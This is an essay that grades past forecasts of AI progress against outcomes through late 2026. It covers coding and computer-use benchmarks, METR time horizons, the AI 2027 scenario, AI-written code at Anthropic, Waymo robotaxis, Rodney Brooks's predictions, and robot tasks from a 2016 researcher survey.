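LEAP's forecast could still be scored as a success. Its question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance. The median expert gave about 10%, which suggests that many overlooked the rule and were forecasting only whether a proof would be found. The Navier–Stokes proof cannot qualify before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve to no, and the experts'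 10% will earn a good Brier score. The institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve to no as well.

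## Software and computer work

Forecasts about software were more accurate than those about mathematics, but they erred in both directions. In one survey, people who mostly expected rapid progress overestimated AI's score on the best-known coding test and underestimated its score on a hacking test.

### Four benchmarks in one survey

This was the AI Digest survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and most were early in their careers: of the 73% with some professional or academic experience of AI, four-fifths had five years of it or less. Besides FrontierMath, they forecast scores on four benchmarks, for which Epoch AI gives these figures:

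| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 small problems that people reported in real Python projects. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 71.7% soon after the survey opened. The median forecast implied a rise of 16 points from that score, but the record rose by only nine. Respondents who expected a high score wrote that labs work hard on this test, that its tasks suit models trained to reason step by step, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the result slightly puzzling.

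The test's ceiling may partly explain why respondents overestimated the score. Between 5% and 10% of the problems are probably faulty, and the models Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved 87% of all the problems. The median respondent therefore expected one model to do slightly better than all of those models combined. The *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated the score, putting it at 85% by mid-2025, when the best model had 74.5%.

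Cybench uses tasks from professional "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors find and exploit a weakness in a system. The model must complete each task without hints about the steps. Many respondents forecast low scores because they expected labs not to publish high ones, but they still took the risk of AI hacking seriously. Their median forecast gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during the year, which it did.

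OSWorld tests simple office chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. A model can do much of the test by typing commands, without looking at the screen, but respondents with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on understanding what is on the screen, which is difficult for language models. The miss of almost 13 points is hard to interpret, though, because the test's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, after the forecasts were made and before the result came in.

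RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. The starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. Respondents correctly expected AI to do slightly better than the experts. The result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models released that year might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest the test allows, probably because they had not looked up the limit.

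Up to about 150 respondents per question also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell inside 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, and 70% of those for Cybench. Most respondents who gave a range for Cybench had therefore allowed for the actual score of 82%, though the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421 forecasters, but she reported on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

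### A coding test with 15 problems

Forecasts for a harder coding test were much further off. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the LEAP panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a record of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025.

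Progress that the median expert expected to take five years took a few weeks, but the test makes the error look bigger than it was. A reader commenting on the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 60%, so a little luck can move the record by several years of expected progress.

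Forecasters did worst on this test when the best score so far was near zero, and their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high when the best score was already near the maximum. This suggests that many people add a moderate number of points to the current score, although the forecast for FrontierMath, which also started near zero, was accurate.

### How a time horizon is measured

A percentage on a fixed test stops being informative once models solve nearly everything. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a scale without a ceiling, the time horizon. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes three steps. Researchers first record how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run a model on the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is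 the human time at which that chance equals a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. The standard curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls with length. A task with $t = h$ has a 50% chance. For an 80% chance, $(t/h)^{\beta}$ must equal 1/4, so if $\beta$ is 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Forecasts at the two levels can't be compared directly.

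A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish in minutes. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can do half of what an employee does in an afternoon.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the calculation, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

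Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for AI to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extended a trend that included the easy stretch had some reason to expect progress to slow afterwards, but it did not.

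### Forecasts of time horizons

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. The best model's 50% horizon was then about an hour. A forecast for a later date implies a doubling time too. The LEAP experts, for example, were told in April 2026 that the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and their median forecast for the end of the year, 8.4 months away, was 3.4 hours:

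$$\frac{8.4}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)} \approx 7.1 \text{ months}$$

The table puts the main forecasts for the end of 2026 on this footing.

| Forecast | Horizon at the time | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | 4 h 49 min (at 50%) | 24 h | 5 months |
| Cotra, by March 2026 | About 12 h (at 50%) | Over 100 h | 3.3 months or less |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 1.5 h (at 80%) | 3.4 h | 7.1 months |
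| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | 1.5 h (at 80%) | 3.5 h | 6.9 months |
| LEAP public, spring 2026 | 1.5 h (at 80%) | 3 h | 8.4 months |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured doubling time of about 3.6 months by November 2026. The LEAP experts and superforecasters had in effect forecast that the March 2025 trend would continue, although faster growth had been visible for a year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before their survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's forecast for December and had almost reached the forecasts of the other two groups.

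Cotra started from a similar calculation in January. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised that to 24 in case the recent acceleration lasted. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. By March, in a second post on Planned Obsolescence, she had withdrawn the forecast as much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

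The evidence for that revision was noisy. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the January forecast that Cotra withdrew looks closer than the later guess that replaced it. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. But METR measured this on a new set of longer and harder tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12 hours measured in February for Opus 4.6. If a 12-hour horizon in February had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached almost 70 hours by November. Some of the gap between 27 and 70 hours must come from the change of tasks or from an overestimate of Opus 4.6's horizon. Cotra's January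 forecast allowed for new tasks, so on its own terms it may well prove accurate. Her later guess was about the old kind of task, and METR no longer has enough hard tasks of that kind to test it.

METR had little choice but to change the tasks, since people could do most of the original ones in eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It had already made a smaller change in January 2026, when it added longer tasks, dropped flawed ones and found a faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to that change, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

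The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made errors in both directions within about a year. Early in 2025, he found the case for very fast progress reasonably compelling, perhaps with a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. That didn't happen, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days. He then expected slightly slower progress in 2026, but reversed that view by the spring in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

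His largest error was about big software projects in which the AI can easily check its own results and needs few new ideas. He had expected horizons on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but by March 2026 he thought they were about 20 times as long, somewhere between a month and several years. In his own trials, AI agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on two large programs after an hour or two of written guidance, though the code was of low quality. The agents could write tests and then keep correcting the program until it passed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. On a machine-learning problem that depended more on good ideas, the same set-up made a few days to just over a week of progress.

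METR's latest tests show the same pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 2025 forecast that AI would do days of software work by late 2026 was right for tasks with checkable answers, but the same forecast for research judgement would have been wrong.

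Several of Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 were about computer work that has no benchmark. In January she gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including invitations, food and budget, and about a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding for 100. She also gave about an 80% chance that it could make a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt, and about the same chance that it could make a coherent four-minute video. These forecasts are closer to what most people want from AI than a SWE-bench score is, but somebody has to judge what counts as success. Cotra reviewed the list in August in *Hurtling through 2026* and delegated much of the scoring to two AI models.

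### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made dated predictions for many quantities, including benchmark scores, time horizons, computing power and company finances. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, found that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In a note added in July, it used newer data to raise this estimate to about 75%.

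The multiplier works like the pace ratio, but for quantities that grow continuously. For each one, take the value reached by a given date, find when the scenario reached the same value, and divide the scenario's wait by the real one:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{time the scenario took to reach the value}}{\text{time it really took}}$$

In the scenario, for example, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so the multiplier is about 0.33 (two months divided by six).

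The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The authors first averaged within categories such as benchmarks or finances, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They think the first method is better, but the choice of method affects the figure as much as everything they learned between February and July.

The result also depends on what counts as the prediction, because the graph of coding time horizons published with the scenario contained an error. Horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model that was supposed to produce it. The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial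 speed-up, rather than because the speed-up had grown so slowly since.

Nine months later, in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, one of the fastest well-known scenarios had overestimated AI's effect on research in 2025 and underestimated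 it in 2026.

They had made a smaller correction in the same direction in April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote that AI had progressed faster at coding over the previous three to five months than they expected. Two of them cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Todd's figure of 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace comes from their next regrading, in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

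The same milestone can arrive later than *AI 2027* predicted and earlier than most forecasters expected. Suppose the scenario predicts a milestone after 18 months, a typical expert expects it after 48, and it arrives after 24. The ratio of predicted to actual time is 18/24, or 0.75, for the scenario and 48/24, or 2, for the expert, so the scenario was too fast but still much closer.

As Todd points out, the scenario was also meant to describe the single most likely course of events, rather than a median forecast. A project can run several years late but has less room to finish early, so the most likely date usually comes before the median. Even well-calibrated forecasters should expect events to run behind their most likely course more often than not. A multiplier of 0.75 is therefore weaker evidence of over-optimism than the same ratio would be for a median forecast.

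### Who writes the code

Company leaders made bolder claims about software than any of these groups. In the best-known one, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). As reported, he didn't specify whose code.

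The prediction failed if it meant all the code that programmers write anywhere. Intelligibberish found that it had not come true by September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts it as missed. The ledger selects the most prominent public predictions, so its tally of one success in five is weak evidence of how well company leaders forecast in general.

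If the forecast meant Anthropic's own code, it was late but not absurd. Claude wrote under 10% of the code the company merged into its products in February 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). By early November the share was 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The forecast therefore took 14 to 20 months to come true, a pace ratio of only 0.3 to 0.43 even against the longer deadline of six months. This is at or just beyond the slow end of Todd's rule that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months. The second half of the forecast also failed for Anthropic, since AI was not writing essentially all of its code by March 2026.

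A share of code is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, because programmers still have to decide what to build and check what the model wrote. If AI wrote 80% of a company's code and this saved 80% of its programmers' time, they would be five times as productive. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold speedup in an internal survey in April. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part.

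Checking matters because code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog cites a METR finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that pass the automatic tests. Under their review, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about eight.

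## Self-driving cars

In the mid-2010s, many carmakers and technology companies predicted that self-driving cars would be available by 2022, which was far too early. As of late 2026, the leading company, Waymo, runs taxis without drivers in 15 US cities, but only inside areas it has mapped. A car that can take its owner anywhere without help still seems some way off. AI researchers and sceptics gave later dates, which were more accurate, but the best-known sceptic, Rodney Brooks, can defend one of his dates only with a strict definition of "driverless".

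### What the companies promised

Engineers describe driving automation in levels. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over, but it may work only in certain areas or weather. A level 5 car has no such limits, and at the start of 2026 no company claimed to have one. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that "self-driving car" once meant a family car that would go wherever its owner asked. Most people now use the phrase for robotaxis, taxis with nobody at the wheel. A forecast can therefore be right about robotaxis in one city and wrong about the family car.

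Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, made the most famous promises. According to Hiltzik's *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), he predicted in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021. Up to 2017, carmakers, developers and ride-hailing firms such as Uber were also predicting self-driving cars by 2022.

A few people publicly disagreed. Technology columnist Cringely (2019) forecast in March 2019 that the cars would not arrive that year, whatever Musk said. Cringely cited difficulties including legal liability, which had led Caterpillar's lawyers to stop the company from selling a self-driving harvester in the 1990s.

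| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla in 2018, with approval by 2021 | Neither |
| Carmakers, developers and ride-hailing firms, up to 2017 | Self-driving cars available by 2022 | Robotaxis in a few cities by 2023, but no family car |
| ESPAI researchers, 2016 | Machines better than people at driving a truck by 2027 | Not due |
| Cringely, March 2019 | No self-driving cars in 2019 | Right |
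| Musk, October 2025 | 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | By November he had cut the target to about 60 |
| Waymo, by January 2026 | Ten US cities by the end of 2026 | 14 by September |

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the exception among the companies because it expanded faster than it planned. It served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to add five more in 2026. By early September it had added nine, most recently Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

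Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. By January 2026 the target dates for 18 of them had passed, and by his count none had come true. He chose them to show how strong the hype was, and he doesn't count robotaxis that get remote human help as self-driving. The chart is good evidence that prominent companies were badly wrong, but it can't show how often a typical forecaster was wrong.

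How late the cars were depends on what the forecast was about. Musk's three-year forecast has a pace ratio of 0.3 or less, since Brooks reported in mid-2026 that Tesla's robotaxis still had a person inside or in a car following behind. For the industry's forecast of 2022, made around 2017, Brooks's scorecard offers a useful comparison: by 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that resembled an ordinary taxi service. If that counts, the pace ratio is

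$$\frac{2022 - 2017}{2024 - 2017} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

If the forecast meant a family car that drives anywhere, nine years have passed and the ratio is below 0.56.

AI researchers were more cautious. In the 2016 ESPAI survey, their median forecast for when truck driving could be automated was about 11 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Researchers from Asia said 10.2 years, North Americans 10.6 and Europeans 13.2. They agreed much more closely on this than on automating all jobs, where the Asian and North American medians were 64 years apart. Because the forecast is about when the job could be automated, it could come true while people still drive most trucks. It also gave little support to the fear that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear, which *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) lists among the hype of the time.

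### Waymo in late 2026

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular robotaxi service in the downtown of a major US city. It suspended operations in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and General Motors closed it a year later. Amazon's Zoox is a distant second to Waymo. In January 2026, Zoox offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

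Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of that year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50% more than a year earlier, but Waymo drove nearly half its miles that quarter without a passenger.

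Waymo prepares each new area separately. Before a planned launch in a German city, it was to map the streets and test the cars with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Once a service is running, it can grow quickly. In October, Waymo expanded its coverage by nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). But success in 15 prepared areas is only weak evidence that the same car could cope on any road.

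Waymo's safety record is very good on the roads it uses. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common than with human drivers.

This is the company's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that regulators require, and it adjusts for the parts of each city where the cars drive most. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads Waymo had already mapped.

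Freeways have been harder. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after safety incidents and resumed at the end of July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, although the incidents near one site on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

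The same week, the federal safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Construction zones and school buses are ordinary parts of driving, so a car would have to handle both to replace human drivers everywhere.

### Brooks's predictions

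Brooks published his dated predictions on 1 January 2018, when many people thought him very pessimistic. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Some add a year by which it will happen, and a few say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. These are the main ones about driverless taxis:

| Prediction | Date | Position in late 2026, if remote help is allowed |
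|---|---|---|
| A service in a major US city with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | San Francisco had a service by 2023 |
| Services over wider areas in ten major cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| A service in a major city with any pick-up and drop-off point | No earlier than 2032 | San Francisco had something close by 2024 |
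| Services on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | No earlier than 2035 | Not due |

Brooks marks a prediction green if it was right, red if he was too pessimistic and the event came before his date, and blue if he was too optimistic. A "no earlier than" prediction turns green once its year arrives without the event. He has sometimes added light blue to mark a long delay.

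High scores are easy to get under this system, since someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside everything would have a perfect record so far. Brooks's predictions are more informative because his dates were near enough that events could have proved them wrong, and because companies were promising the same things by earlier dates.

Brooks says he was a little too optimistic overall. He expected a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031, but he now knows of no city, except perhaps Singapore, that has even considered it. He also expected people to use the same car as a driverless taxi at some times and drive it themselves at others. Tesla had sold buyers on that idea, and Brooks writes that he "got suckered" by Musk's hype. He says he was also too optimistic about robots and electric cars. He had predicted that electric cars would reach 30%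 of US sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

In mid-2026 Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct, 18 months before its deadline. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year and thought it could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has since reached 15, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50. The count is also ambiguous, because San Francisco and San Jose are both among the 100 biggest cities but share one Waymo service area. Brooks will probably be right, but waiting would have been safer.

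### Whether remote help counts

Only Brooks's prediction for 2032 is in dispute. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like what he described, eight years early. If the service counts, he predicted a wait of at least 14 years and the actual wait was six or seven, which would be a large undershoot, with a pace ratio of at least 2. Brooks doesn't mark it as an undershoot because people at Waymo sometimes help the cars remotely.

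The objection to Brooks's position is that these people don't drive. They answer a question or suggest a route, and the car does the steering and braking. They are also needed less often than he thought. In January 2026 he wrote that companies didn't publish the rate but that people believed it to be once every few miles. Hubbard's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles:

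$$\frac{33{,}300{,}000}{161{,}824} \approx 206 \text{ miles per stop}$$

That is about four stops per 100 rides. Cars may also get advice without stopping, but the total rate of help would have to be far higher to match Brooks's figure.

Brooks replies that the companies promised cars that needed no people, and that level 4 means the same. He says Waymo relies on three groups: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who give the cars commands, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. Their wages reduce the saving from not having a driver, which was a large part of the reason for building robotaxis.

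He also points to a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that cars blocked junctions while waiting for answers. Even if cars rarely need help on average, delays like these can occur when many need it at once.

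Brooks is right that remote help matters for forecasts about cost. In January 2023 he called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023). That forecast is still open. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though the division also includes other businesses.

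The objection is stronger for a forecast about whether passengers can hail a car with nobody at the wheel. Brooks himself agreed to count remotely assisted taxis for the 50-city prediction, which he expects to get right under either definition. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it red.

### How fast robotaxis will spread

Level 4 vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected them to provide 7.3% in 2027, which means the share would triple every year.

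The superforecaster Dan Mayland expected only 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, as he told the Forecasting Research Institute. He started from evidence that the service was doubling each year, which gives

$$0.27\% \times 2^3 \approx 2.2\% \qquad 0.27\% \times 2^6 \approx 17.3\%$$

Mayland then considered what could make his forecast wrong. Light regulation might let Musk turn many existing Teslas into robotaxis at once, or an accident might provoke a backlash and set growth back a year. He thought other experts had paid too little attention to factories, capital and regulation. Even if AI improved quickly, companies would still have to expand city by city and satisfy one set of rules after another.

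California's record supports his emphasis on regulation, though the state made the decisions there, and each covered many cities. In August 2026 the state approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, and in November it ordered the company's driverless cars off every freeway in California. Waymo's own freeway pause earlier in the year may also have slowed growth. Hubbard estimates that weekly rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level.

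Waymo's growth so far looks closer to Mayland's forecast than to the experts'. Waymo gave 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In September 2026 it gave 357,000 a week in California, which accounts for 55% of the driverless miles in Waymo's safety data. That suggests a total of roughly 650,000 rides a week, 2.6 times as many as 17 months earlier, which means rides doubled about every year. The estimate is rough, and probably low, because the safety data leave out the newest cities.

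eWeek had extended the earlier growth rate, about 25-fold in two years, and suggested that Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026. By the same rough method, the total that spring was nearer 600,000. Extending a trend from a very small base overestimated growth here, whereas on several AI benchmarks forecasters went wrong by expecting too little from a low starting score.

The experts' forecast of 7.3% is for 2027. Waymo plans to have five times as many cars by the end of that year, which could bring the share closer to that figure. If robotaxis now provide about 1% of trips, as Mayland's path implies, and rides grow as fast as the fleet, Waymo would reach about 5%. That would be below the experts' forecast and above Mayland's.

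## Robots

The 2016 survey of AI researchers included three physical tasks. Robots could run fast enough on schedule, but they are behind schedule on folding laundry and probably still can't build every LEGO set, a task whose median forecast date passed in mid-2026. Makers of humanoid robots have promised far more, but most humanoids built so far do no commercial work.

### Three tasks from the 2016 survey

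Grace and colleagues describe three tasks for robots. The first is to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" with a two-legged robot. The second is to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The third is to assemble "any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions" with robot hardware that isn't specialised for the job. Levermore judged in February 2023 that robots could do none of them.

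| Task | Wait for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (years) | Strict verdict, late 2026 | Lenient verdict, late 2026 | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km race | 5, 10, 20 | Not shown in a race against the fastest runners | Achieved by April 2026 | About 1 (lenient) |
| Laundry | 2, 5.5, 10 | Probably still too slow | Achieved by February 2026 | Below 0.53 (strict), at least 0.57 (lenient) |
| LEGO | 5, 10, 15 | Very probably not achieved | Probably not achieved | Below 0.96 |

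The running forecast was almost exactly right. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid called Flash ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, steering itself, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. At Flash's average pace, 5 km would take

$$\frac{50.43 \text{ min}}{21.1 \text{ km}} \times 5 \text{ km} \approx 11.95 \text{ min}$$

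and the fastest people need about twelve and a half minutes. A strict judge could still ask for an actual 5 km race against them. But the survey asked only when the task would be feasible, and a robot that can keep up this pace for 21 km passes that test. Since the survey's definition gives a lab a year, the task may have been feasible up to a year before Flash's run.

A year earlier, the forecast looked likely to fail. At the first Beijing race, in 2025, 21 robots started and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours, and human operators had to guide most of the robots along the course.

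Of the three forecasts, the one for laundry was the most clearly too optimistic. The researchers gave a 90% chance that it would be feasible by mid-2026. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, found that folding laundry was one of the two household tasks closest to real use. Robots could do it fairly reliably, including in homes and with clothes they had not seen in training. But robots were typically three to ten times slower than people across the tasks in the review, and the survey asked for a shop worker's speed. Unless folding has become several times faster since February, robots still fail the strict test.

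Lack of effort is a poor explanation in the case of laundry, although it may explain why no program had mastered Angry Birds. Laundry is one of the two chores people most often say they want a robot to do, and several well-funded companies have worked on it.

The LEGO forecast is only a few months overdue, so the miss could still be small. The word "any" makes the task hard, because it covers sets with thousands of pieces. The nearest well-studied task is assembling flat-pack furniture. Rivière and Denain rate assembling an IKEA dressing table at "early research stage", the lowest of their five grades. The best attempt they found was a robot at Berkeley that held identical planks in place while a person put in all the screws. Robots can fit small objects together, as LEGO requires, but slowly, and usually only the objects they trained on. If a robot can first build any set in 2031, the pace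 ratio will be about 0.67.

The researchers' forecasts implied that robots would manage about two of the three tasks by now. They have managed one if the laundry task requires human speed and two if it doesn't. With probabilities of 90% for laundry and 50% for each of the other tasks, the Brier score is 0.44 if human speed is required and 0.17 if it isn't. Three tasks are too few to show that AI researchers are generally too optimistic about robots, especially when the result depends so much on the phrase "as fast as".

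Researchers in later ESPAI surveys got the order wrong. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for LEGO and laundry moved earlier by more than almost any others, while the forecast for the race moved a little later. In October 2023 the researchers expected laundry first, then LEGO, then the race, all by 2033. The race came first, two and a half years after they answered. They gave only six of the 39 tasks less than an even chance within ten years, and one of those was a new physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a house from a one-sentence request.

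### Why running came before folding

By August 2026 a humanoid had also run 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026) reports that roboticists were unimpressed, because sprinting is the easy part of building a useful robot. Two days after that article appeared, ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) put the humanoid record at 8.86 seconds.

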